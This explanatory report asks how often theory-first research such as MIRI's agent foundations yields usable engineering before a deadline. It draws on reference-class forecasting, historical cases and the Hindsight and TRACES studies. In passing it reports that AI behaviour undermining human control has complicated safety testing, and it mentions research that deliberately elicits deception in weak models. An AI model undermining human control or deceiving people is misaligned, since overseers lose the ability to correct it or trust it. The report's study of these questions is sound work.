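# How often theory-first research delivers usable engineering in time

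## What the question asks and what counts as an answer

A theory-first research programme is one whose members say at the outset that a conceptual or mathematical advance must come before the engineering they want. Some of these programmes also face a deadline. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, Nate Soares said in 2018 that its goal was to resolve enough fundamental confusions about alignment and intelligence that people could think clearly about the technical risks of AI, and to do so before the technology advanced to the point of potential catastrophe.

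The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment in its glossary as an AI system's propensity "to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Researchers also use the word for the technical problem of building systems that have this property. MIRI was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.

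Soares explained the goal with a comparison that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) had worked out at length in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. The piece is set in a world whose engineers build aircraft and speculate about flying to the Moon, but have neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Alfonso, a sceptic, suggests pointing the craft at the Moon and letting the pilot steer. Beth, who works at a "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", replies that nobody can yet describe any path that ends at the Moon, and that a straight line probably isn't one. Her institute studies how fast an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth without air, would have to fire a ball for it to circle the planet indefinitely. It also studies how to get from a changing acceleration to a position by adding up ever smaller vectors, which is in effect integral calculus. Alfonso keeps objecting that nobody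 will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that people who could plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so being unable to solve it is a bad sign.

The comparison also shows where a deadline might come from. An earlier essay about MIRI's work, published on the website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, noted that aiming at the Moon may require theory that getting off the ground does not. The same could hold for AI. Soares thought that developers could reach AGI by trial and improvement without coherent concepts of what they were doing, much as evolution produced human brains with no model of the process. In that case, AGI could arrive whether or not the theory needed to direct it was ready.

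MIRI's kind of theory is called agent foundations. It is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals) are and how they reason, and its practitioners hope it will make alignment possible. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair finds it hard to see how an experiment would help, since the powerful agents in question do not exist yet. The plan is to find the right concepts, prove things about them, and then use the results to help build safe systems.

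MIRI first wanted such work to produce "deconfusion", by which Soares meant making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can, because later mathematicians developed coherent concepts and passed them on.

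### What "usable" means

People who favour agent foundations have expected quite different things from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, reviewed papers, forum posts and conversations with researchers to find out what the theory was supposed to do, and found four separate arguments.

The most modest claim is incidental utility, meaning that theory helps somewhat, but not necessarily more than other safety research. Wei Dai, for instance, argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could fail. Theory meets this standard if it helps one engineer avoid one mistake. Dai nevertheless stopped doing this work, and gave as a reason that better theory could speed up AI capabilities and leave less time for safety.

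Defenders of the deconfusion argument hold that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without clearer concepts of agency, though these need not form a finished theory. Critics have answered that experimental work on machine learning also clears up confusion, perhaps faster. The researcher Rohin Shah has made a more specific objection about how much further reasoning a theory can support. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build two or more further layers of reasoning on it, and imprecise if they can build one at most. Shah expects MIRI's theories to stay imprecise, and thinks a real AI system is more layers away than an imprecise theory of rationality can support.

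The two remaining arguments both require a precise theory, and we can distinguish them with a little logic. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how the advanced AI system x will act".

- Precise specification: there is a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x. Engineers could build that system from the ground up and know why it behaves as it does.
- Prediction: there is a theory that makes P(x) true for every x, including systems that developers built by methods they do not understand.

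The second demand is harder for theorists but may be easier for engineers, because a theory that covers every system also covers those already in use. A theory of a single new design helps only if somebody builds that design and others adopt it. Soares's 2018 programme leaned towards new designs. It included a search for foundations of optimisation to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment method behind modern machine learning, and Soares conceded that the results would not soon be used for practical tasks such as sorting cat pictures. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations outside MIRI, has made it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from it directly.

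Objections to a precise theory come in two kinds. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspects that good reasoning is messy in its details, so no such theory exists. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that finding one would be enough. His examples were Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. Both are exact and much admired, but neither seemed applicable to real AI systems.

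The choice of standard affects the count, because the same work can meet one standard and fail another. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers do not use it and are not supposed to, and that its value lay in making its discoverers less confused. It succeeded by that standard, but if the standard is a precise specification, logical induction is at most a component of one.

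This report counts research as successful if it led to usable engineering, meaning a working system or method that practitioners relied on for the purpose the theorists had in mind. Historians can apply this test to past research in many fields, whereas an outsider cannot easily check whether a researcher has become less confused. The test is stricter than deconfusion, and a defender of MIRI could fairly call it harsh on early-stage work. But Soares accepted it as the eventual test, hoping for concepts coherent enough to allow "rigorous safety engineering by the time AGI arrives".

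### What "in time" means

Soares also hoped to resolve the confusion "in time to port the understanding to those who will need it". That phrase contains two durations. Theory time runs from the posing of a problem to a theory that engineers could use. Translation time runs from there to engineering that works in practice. For a programme that starts when its problem is posed, success requires that

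theory time + translation time < time to the deadline.

The rocket comparison makes the second term easy to overlook, because readers who know how the story ends tend to credit the Moon landing to Newton. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post by a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that Newtonian mechanics would have been useful to a lunar programme but far from sufficient. Astrodynamics, the applied science of spacecraft trajectories, only really developed from the 1930s, and many other problems remained after that. The 282 years between Newton's *Principia* and the first crewed landing don't measure translation time, because for most of them nobody was trying to build a Moon rocket.

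Suppose mathematicians pose a problem in year 0 and need 20 years to reach a usable theory, engineers need another 10 to build something reliable from it, and the deadline is year 25. The theory arrives five years early, but the programme still fails because the engineering is not ready until year 30. Now suppose a second programme takes up the same problem with the same deadline, but earlier scholars have already done 12 of the 20 years' work. It needs 8 years for the rest of the theory and 10 for the engineering, so it finishes in year 18. The second team may be no more skilled than the first, but it had greater maturity at start, meaning that more of the needed theory existed when its programme began, so only the remaining theory time counts toward its total.

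Adding the two durations overestimates the total time when they overlap. If the engineers in the first programme could have begun in year 15 on partial results, and had still needed 10 years, they would have finished in year 25, at the deadline. Whether engineers can begin early depends on the problem. Soares expected the theory to be partly serial, with some confusions impossible to resolve until others had been resolved. That would limit how much a larger staff could speed it up.

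For AI, the right-hand side of the inequality, the deadline, is unknown. Soares acknowledged this in 2018 but still called haste essential. By 2026 the evidence of a problem was less speculative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) reported that AI behaviour that undermines human control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and counted it as an early warning of losing control altogether. This evidence doesn't establish a date, but it makes a distant deadline harder to assume.

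The value of a late theory depends on which of the four arguments one holds. Under incidental utility, a delay loses some of the benefit. Defenders of the other three say that alignment is impossible without the theory, so a theory that comes after the first dangerous system is too late to serve its purpose. Rice and Manheim find the same idea implicit in Dewey's criticism.

### What "how often" means

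One way to estimate these durations is to list the remaining steps and guess how long each will take. Another is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past efforts turned out. The past efforts judged similar enough to use are the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate.

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the American defence research agency. They distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the author and plot are singular information and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. This leads planners into errors that Kahneman and Tversky named the planning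 fallacy. For example, a building is finished on schedule only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial, and people are bad at judging that combined chance by intuition.

Their remedy leaves room for expert judgement and shrinks it towards the average:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average),

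where r is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes. In their example a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and r is 0.6, so the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If estimates of this kind had no predictive value, r would be zero and the forecast would simply be the class average. Kahneman and Tversky were careful to say that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

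*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story of Kahneman's that illustrates the outside view. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum. This is one anecdote resting on one person's memory, but it shows how a count of completed projects can overstate the number that produced something usable.

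Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the idea into a method called reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. The forecast therefore depends on which class is picked. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) has the newest data, covering 11,011 projects, and reports average cost overruns of 1 percent for solar farms, 60 percent for aerospace projects and 233 percent for nuclear waste storage. A forecaster who picked the wrong class could misjudge a project's final cost by a factor of three.

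These figures are only indirect evidence about theory-first research. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the final investment decision, when the necessary science is usually already known, so their projects resemble translation much more than theory. Flyvbjerg also grants that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky gave predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no relevant distributional information. Predicting when a theory of alignment will arrive looks like a similar problem.

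As a partial solution, they suggested comparing a different quantity. Even if the costs of developing two unrelated technologies aren't comparable, we can compare the percentages by which each exceeded its budget. Similarly, we can ask what share of theory-first programmes produced usable engineering before their deadlines, and how long the two stages lasted in each, even though we can't look up how long alignment theory usually takes. Some programmes will be unfinished when we count them. These are censored cases, meaning that we know only their minimum duration. Leaving them out would make theory look faster than it is, so they should be recorded with that minimum. For example, MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, so if its theory is still not usable in 2026, its duration should be recorded as "more than 12 years".

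Some people object to asking how often theory-first research succeeds. Under Altair's essay, one reader objected that the vast majority of pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people hear only about the part that does. Another replied with a list of concepts that came from thought more than experiment, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's relativity of simultaneity, and argued that a base rate of success ignores how valuable the successes were. That is a good argument for science as a whole, where there is time to wait for rare successes, but it helps much less when there is a deadline, because a success could come too late to be useful. It also doesn't answer the first reader's objection. Judging a method by its remembered successes is survivorship bias, and a list of great theoretical ideas leaves out the failures.

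## Lists of historical examples and how to turn them into a fair sample

Supporters of theory-first research list historical examples of theories that people worked out before anyone could build the technology, while critics list technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. Most of the examples are sound, but neither list includes failures, so we can't get a base rate from either.

### Theories that came before the technology

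Nate Soares gave two main examples in MIRI's 2018 defence of deconfusion. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could pass on only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned it into equations. Archimedes did useful work in both branches of calculus long before it was a formal, teachable subject. Soares argued that both fields began to build quickly only after someone had formalised the intuitions. In a footnote, he added Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who rebuilt the logical foundations of calculus.

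These examples show clear concepts helping a field, but they give little reason to expect that help quickly. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus nearly 1,900 years after Archimedes died. Cauchy published his textbook in 1821, when physicists and engineers had already been using calculus for over a century, so its foundations came after much of the practical work.

MIRI (2015) claimed that people have had "reasonable success developing theoretical foundations for technical problems decades in advance" when they put in enough effort. The claim was about a particular method, asking what we still couldn't solve if the problem were far simpler. For instance, nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably fill the universe with diamond, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation, Claude Shannon's 1950 account of how a computer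 could play perfect chess, and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. It thought probability was an especially good parallel to its own work, because philosophers and mathematicians had reasoned themselves into paradoxes about uncertainty for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov succeeded. MIRI concluded that many people who set out to lay the foundations of a new field have succeeded. That may well be true, but to know how often such attempts succeed, we would also need to know how many people tried.

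*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) adds cases in which scientists worked out what physical law would allow before anyone could build it. Some analysed spaceflight before Sputnik. In 1959 Richard Feynman argued that known physics would let us write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Since the 1980s, researchers have also designed algorithms and error correction for quantum computers. When Muehlhauser and Hibbard wrote, nobody could yet build the machines those algorithms needed, so a fair count at the time would have recorded quantum computing as a censored case.

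*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 post by MIRI, uses causation as its example. Philosophers wondered for centuries how we can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that we can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds. MIRI added that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. If that is right, a programme that starts from a philosophical question should expect a longer theory time than one that starts from a well-defined mathematical problem. MIRI put its own field partly in the first group, calling it "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase it took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

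### Technologies that came before the theory

Critics can make a list just as long. Sweden founded its central bank in 1668, but macroeconomics became a separate subject only in the 1930s. People gambled for thousands of years before Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the mathematics of chance in 1654. Codebreakers read messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine, before Shannon published his theory of information in 1948. Henry Bessemer patented a process for making cheap steel in 1856, decades before metallurgists understood the structure of steel. Even critics tend to accept the theory of computation as an exception, since Church and Turing developed it before engineers built general-purpose electronic computers.

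Some of these examples are weaker than they first appear. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski first broke Enigma in 1932 without information theory, but he used the theory of permutations, which was about a century old by then.

The steam engine is the standard example of practice preceding theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712 without an adequate theory, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. But Crawford (2018), a writer on the history of technology, describes a role for theory in James Watt's improvement of Newcomen's design in the 1760s. Watt asked his friend Joseph Black, a chemist, about a puzzling result, and Black explained latent heat, the large amount of heat that water absorbs in turning to steam and gives up in condensing. On Crawford's account, this explanation led Watt directly to the separate condenser, which saved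 coal by letting the cylinder stay hot. Watt later denied that Black's theory had suggested the invention, though he said that Black had taught him how to reason and experiment. Watt's much better engine may therefore have owed something to theory.

Some AI researchers conclude from the whole history of science that theorising about alignment without new evidence is very unlikely to work. They cite examples and also offer an explanation. Each step of a long argument has more valid next steps than anyone could explore, premises are uncertain, and people make mistakes. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-step argument has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of being right throughout. Experiments expose errors before they accumulate. Without experiments, a field tends to split into schools that refine their positions for generations and never settle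 anything.

Evolution complicates the argument for both sides. The theory follows from a few facts that people could always observe: offspring resemble their parents, some individuals leave more offspring than others, and inherited traits affect how many they leave. This fits the view in *Agent foundations* that researchers studying agency already have the information they need and only have to understand it. But Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did not publish the idea until 1858, so people can evidently have the information they need for millennia without understanding it.

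Researchers who make the outside-view argument still want theory, but they recommend building it from measurements of deception and other misaligned behaviour that they deliberately produce in weak models. Their argument is strong against theory that is never tested against evidence, but weaker against theory-first programmes in general, because in most of the cases on the critics' list nobody tried to do the theory first. For example, no banker in 1668 proposed waiting for macroeconomics to be developed. These cases show that engineers can often manage without theory, but they are not evidence about how often theorists succeed when they try.

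### Forgotten failures

In an August 2025 debate among readers of *Agent foundations*, an anonymous critic wrote that approaches which ignore experiment "almost universally fail". The commenter aysja answered with a list of ideas that began as abstract thinking, from Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity to Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic replied that these ideas succeeded only because scientists then studied experiments closely, corrected the early versions and discarded some of them.

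They were partly talking about different approaches. The critic meant theory that stays unchecked against evidence, while the ideas on the other list began as pure theory and were checked later. Altair, who wrote the post, claimed only to be doing the second. Altair described worrying constantly about whether assumptions matched reality, and planned to work out concrete applications once there was a theory strong enough to support claims. After more than three years, there was not yet such a theory to check. This is a reasonable way to work, but the test comes late. A theorist may need years to learn that a theory doesn't apply to anything, while an experimenter with a bad idea may find out within months.

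The critic also complained of survivorship bias, and aysja replied that people forget most experiments too. We can work out how much this reply achieves. Let p be the true success rate of some kind of research, s the chance that a success gets onto a list, and f the chance that a failure does. Then

odds of success on the list = (s / f) × p / (1 − p).

Suppose that 20 out of 200 theoretical programmes succeed, and that people remember 90 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. A list drawn from memory will have 18 successes and 9 failures, so theory will seem to succeed 67 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Now suppose that 40 out of 200 experimental programmes succeed, and that people remember successes and failures at the same rates as before. That list will have 36 successes and 8 failures, so experiment will seem to succeed 82 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.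 The true odds of success are 1 to 9 for theory and 1 to 4 for experiment, so the odds for experiment are 2.25 times as good. The odds on the lists are 2 to 1 and 4.5 to 1, so the ratio between them is still 2.25.

This means aysja was right that the bias cancels when we compare the two approaches, provided people forget both kinds of failure equally easily. But someone with a deadline needs to know p itself, and the estimate of p stays biased even if the forgetting is equal. The forgetting is also probably unequal. Altair remarked that even more work is discarded before it becomes a theorem than after. Such work leaves few traces, so f is probably lower for theory, and a list of remembered cases would then overstate theory's success rate more than experiment's.

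As aysja also stressed, theory's successes are very valuable. That value can justify funding research with a 2 percent chance of working, but it does not raise that chance.

### Crediting a result to a theory

Even with a complete record of every attempt, we would have to decide which technologies to credit to which theories. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay by a researcher at PIBBSS, illustrates the difficulty with two questions: which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without the theory of relativity, and how would biology differ today if Darwin's theory had come 50 years later?

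Relativity deserves some credit for GPS, but less than people often give it. The theory predicts that a GPS satellite's clock will run slightly faster than one on the ground, and a navigation system that ignored this would soon give wrong positions. In 1977, when American engineers launched a test satellite for what became GPS, they left the relativity correction off for about 20 days and measured the drift. It matched the prediction to within about 1 percent. Engineers who knew nothing about relativity could have made the same measurement and adjusted the clock. They would have had a working system without knowing why the clock drifted.

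Comparing a theory-first project with another project helps only if the two are otherwise alike. The developers of Cardano, a blockchain that launched in 2017, base their designs on published research and formal methods. Ethereum's developers moved faster and put up with expensive security failures. Ethereum has far more users, but it also launched two years earlier in a market where users attract more users, so its lead isn't clear evidence against starting with theory.

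Researchers' opinions about what their theory achieved are not reliable either. The PIBBSS essay describes "elegance traps", in which theorists with a promising early result extend their programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas, and wrongly convince themselves that it has applications. This is another reason to ask whether practitioners outside the programme relied on the result.

### The reference class problem

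In 1866 the English logician John Venn described a difficulty that philosophers now call the reference class problem. Suppose you want to know the chance that a particular flight will crash. You could look up the record of all aircraft, of that model of aircraft, or of that airline over the past ten years. The flight belongs to all of these classes, and each has a different crash rate. A narrower class resembles your case more closely, but its rate is less reliable because it has fewer examples, and probability theory has no rule for deciding how narrow the class should be.

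Readers of *Agent foundations* disagreed about its reference class. Altair's main comparison was with the theory of computation, whose founders could make progress without checking against reality once they had the right definition. The anonymous critic, quoting the AI researcher Conor Leahy, suggested that computation may be a rare example of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat formal version. Mateusz Bagiński thought a better match might be the study of complex systems, where theorists can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe much of the behaviour. Nate Showell chose string theory, because string theorists also study things that nobody can test. Altair rejected that comparison, saying the goal was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

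Even one person can change their mind about which reference class a field belongs in. The critic quoted an old argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that physics is a misleading model for the study of intelligence. Ngo had argued that planets happen to follow simple equations, but someone looking for equations of human happiness might spend a long time on elegant and useless ones. Ngo then joined the discussion to say that he had changed his mind dramatically, and now thinks we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

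These people could agree on every historical fact and still get different base rates, partly because they classify agent foundations by how tidy its subject will prove to be. We won't know that until somebody finishes the theory or gives up. It would be better to classify a programme by what an outsider could have observed when it began, such as what its members said they needed and what they promised to deliver.

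### A rule for choosing cases

That suggests three conditions for including a case in the sample:

- At the outset, the members of the programme said that a conceptual or mathematical advance had to come before the engineering.
- They named the engineering that they wanted.
- The person compiling the sample would have included the case whatever its outcome, including failure.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Histories of successful technologies are a poor source of cases because they leave out programmes that led nowhere. Research proposals, prize announcements and manifestos are better, since their writers did not yet know how things would turn out.

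This rule removes most of both lists. Nobody involved in early gambling, central banking or steam power was waiting for a theory, and neither Archimedes nor Cauchy had promised any engineering. Turing's case depends on his motives. Altair wrote that Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers, but two readers objected that he was solving a purely mathematical problem posed by David Hilbert, which would exclude him.

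The rule also brings in failures that neither side mentions. In the late 1670s Gottfried Leibniz proposed a universal symbolic language and a method of settling arguments by calculating in it. He thought a few well-chosen people could finish the job in five years. The idea later inspired logicians, but nobody has produced the method he described. Leibniz said what theory he needed, what it was for and how long it would take, so his programme belongs in the sample as a failure.

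A rule this strict leaves out every theory that proved useful by accident, and those may be the majority of useful theories. This is acceptable here because a group with a deadline can't plan on luck. A more serious problem is that few cases will qualify. If we found ten and all of them had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as one in four, since that rate would produce ten failures in a row about 6 percent of the time.

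For each case, the compiler then records maturity at start, theory time, translation time, deadline, and outcome. Maturity is low if the main concepts are missing, partial if the concepts exist but engineers can't yet calculate with them, and high if engineers could begin from published results. Theory time and translation time are in years, with a range where historians could reasonably disagree about a date. The deadline entry gives the date and who or what set it. The outcome is delivered in time, delivered late, abandoned, or unfinished, or simply "delivered" if there was no deadline.

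### Electromagnetism as a worked example

Faraday and Maxwell are a good test of these categories because the dates are well known and the case looks simple. In 1831 Faraday discovered that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. He pictured lines of force filling the space around magnets and wires, and in 1846 he speculated that light might be a vibration in those lines, but he didn't know enough mathematics to develop the idea. Maxwell began to put the lines of force into mathematical form in 1855. By 1865 he had published a theory in which electric and magnetic disturbances travel together as waves at the speed of light. The 1865 paper has 20 equations, though Nate Soares says Maxwell expressed Faraday's intuitions in three lines. Oliver Heaviside condensed the equations in the 1880s into the four that students learn today.

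Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves between 1886 and 1888. In 1892 William Crookes proposed in a magazine article using them for wireless telegraphy. Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on such a system in 1896 and sent a message across the English Channel in 1899. That same year, the crew of a lightship off the coast of Kent used one of his sets to call for help when another vessel ran aground. 1899 is therefore a fair date for usable engineering, because sailors were relying on the system by then. Someone with a stricter standard might choose 1901, the year of Marconi's first transatlantic signal.

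The coding depends heavily on the chosen starting point, which could be Faraday's discovery or Crookes's proposal, when somebody first had wireless telegraphy as a goal.

| | Clock starts in 1831 (Faraday) | Clock starts in 1892 (Crookes) |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity at start | Low | High |
| Theory time | 34 years (1831 to 1865) | None remaining |
| Translation time | 34 years (1865 to 1899) | 7 years (1892 to 1899) |
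| Deadline | None | None |
| Outcome | Delivered | Delivered |

Radio took 68 years to arrive if we count from one starting point and 7 if we count from the other. Both figures are correct, but the longer one includes decades in which nobody was trying to build a radio. The shorter one shows how quickly engineers can work when they have a goal and a theory that experimenters have already confirmed. A theorist who cites radio as encouragement for a new programme should say which starting point that programme resembles.

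The date when a theory became usable matters less than the start and end dates, because the total time depends only on those two. Someone could argue that Maxwell's theory was not usable until Hertz confirmed it in 1888. Theory time would then be 57 years and translation time 11, but the total would still be 68. Historians who disagree about the middle date can still agree on whether the whole effort would have met a deadline.

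Neither version of the case satisfies the inclusion rule. Faraday and Maxwell were not trying to build a radio. Crookes did have that goal, but he thought it needed better transmitters and receivers, not new theory. MIRI's example should therefore stay out of the base rate. Critics could also draw on the same field for their own list, since the Great Western Railway was using an electric telegraph on its line out of London in 1839, 26 years before Maxwell's theory.

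## Studies that look back from finished technologies

Some studies take a set of finished technologies and trace each one back to the research behind it, which is a fairer way to choose cases than relying on memory. The US government paid for two large studies of this kind in the 1960s, and economists have since done similar work with millions of patents.

### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the American Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and by the mid-1960s sceptics wanted to know what the money had produced. In July 1965 Harold Brown, who ran the department's research, ordered an investigation. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines,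 a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite.

Teams of military and civilian engineers from the department looked for science and technology in each system that its predecessor had lacked. They read the design documents and asked the system's engineers where they had got each new component or technique. Then they interviewed the people the engineers named, repeating the question until they reached the person who first had the idea. They called each step an event, meaning a novel idea together with the work of examining or testing it. The teams documented 710 events, which they thought were between a third and a half of what a fuller search would have found.

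The team deliberately did not trace technologies very far back. If the predecessor had used a cruder version of a technology, they traced it only to the predecessor's development. Otherwise they stopped at about 1945, although they accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935.

The teams classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. They also divided basic research by motive into directed research, which addressed a problem somebody had posed, and undirected research, which scientists did mainly to extend knowledge. Hindsight became notorious for finding that undirected science accounted for 0.3 percent of the events, or about two out of 710.

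Even directed science rarely came before the engineering it helped. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who ran the project, knew of only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something. One was the transistor and related devices, and the other was the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a process that engineers were already using, which helped engineers improve it. For instance, radar operators had trouble extracting information from their signals, so researchers worked on the theory of filters, and engineers then built much better radars. This resembles the critics' examples of practice preceding theory.

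The engineers also relied on older theory. Fewer than 16 percent of the technological events drew on science done after 1935. The rest were applications of nineteenth-century theory, products of trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Isenson remarked that counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the 20 systems would give a total far larger than the number of recent events. The engineers had learned this theory as students, and many of the textbooks they relied on most were at least 15 years old, so maturity at start was very high. The 0.3 percent figure reflects how little new undirected science engineers needed when they already had mechanics and electromagnetism, and we can't infer from it how they would have managed without them.

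Hindsight also provides some of the best-known figures for delay. The median time from a result in directed basic research to its use in weapon design was nine years. For some undirected research it was 20 years or more, but the sample included too few undirected events to give a reliable estimate.

The teams also noticed that officials had been too optimistic about how much research remained. Before the department began developing the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, its officials were assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. The dates of the events showed that this was wrong in all three cases. About 41 percent of the events for Lance came after development had started, as did 60 percent of those for a later version of Minuteman. Isenson blamed engineers' habit of extrapolating from experience, which becomes less reliable the more a new system differs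 from earlier ones. Systems that first went through an experimental stage, such as the sea mines, typically entered full development with about a third as many unsolved problems as other systems. Translation therefore includes a good deal of research, and people about to start it tend to underestimate how much.

### TRACES

Hindsight alarmed supporters of basic research, and the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of it in the United States, commissioned its own study. The Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES).

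TRACES covered five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way to study unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas. It set no cut-off date, and some of its histories begin in the 1850s. It classed research as "non-mission" if scientists did it for the sake of knowledge, without special regard for its use, and as "mission-oriented" if they did it to gather information for a specific application. A third category covered development. About 70 percent of the events in the histories were non-mission research.

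The history of ferrites, magnetic ceramics that engineers used for memory in early computers, is a good example of what the researchers counted. It starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years between some steps. Activity peaked in the 1930s, and the history ends in the early 1950s, when manufacturers first put ferrites into commercial computers.

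In all five cases together, much of the non-mission research was finished long before anyone used it:

| Years before the innovation | Share of non-mission events that had already happened | Share of mission-oriented events that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

These intervals do not count as theory times, because the crystal chemists of 1895 were not trying to store data. Their work fails the inclusion rule in the previous section because they had not named an engineering goal. The five histories show that useful technologies often depend on old research done for other purposes.

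### Why the two studies disagree

Hindsight attributed 0.3 percent of events to curiosity, and TRACES attributed 70 percent. The usual explanation is that Hindsight's window was too short, which we can test with the TRACES figures. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are non-mission, and excluding those more than 20 years before the innovation would leave 30 percent of them, or 21. If the other 30 events all followed the timing of mission-oriented research, 62 percent of them, or about 19, would remain. Non-mission research would still make up just over half of the total, far more than 0.3 percent, so a 20-year window explains only part of the gap.

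Defenders of Hindsight have also argued that its window was long enough, because its histories contain fewer events as one goes back beyond about five years before a system's development. If the window had cut off a large body of relevant work, they reason, many events should have fallen close to its edge. This argument is fairly convincing for engineering, which supplied most of the events, but less so for science. In the TRACES histories, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight could have found a quiet period and still missed an earlier burst of activity.

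The choice of technologies probably matters more than the window. Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier one that did roughly the same job, so it mostly measured what engineers need in order to improve something that already works. TRACES looked at new technologies and stopped when they were introduced, before engineers had spent decades refining them. Isenson recognized that the Hindsight finding applied only where the old and new systems were technologically similar. Isenson expected that in a study of the first atomic bomb, a small number of events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists would account for most of the result.

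The two groups also defined their categories differently. Hindsight counted research as directed if the scientist had an identifiable general problem in mind, such as how to make better magnetic materials for electronics. TRACES counted research as mission-oriented only if it was for a specific application. The same work on magnetic materials could therefore be directed research in Hindsight and non-mission research in TRACES. Each TRACES team also classified its own events without detailed common rules, which left plenty of room for judgement.

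Hindsight also counted every event equally, so the discovery behind a transistor had the same weight as a better way of welding aluminium for a howitzer. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reasonably argued that every advance in a system is necessary, so none deserves most of the credit. A transistor is of little use in a missile's computer if the capacitors are large and leaky and the power supply is a lead battery. But the argument works only within a single system, as the investigators admitted. An advance that engineers use in hundreds of systems must be worth more than one they use in a single howitzer. Fundamental discoveries tend to be used in many systems, so a count of events understates their importance.

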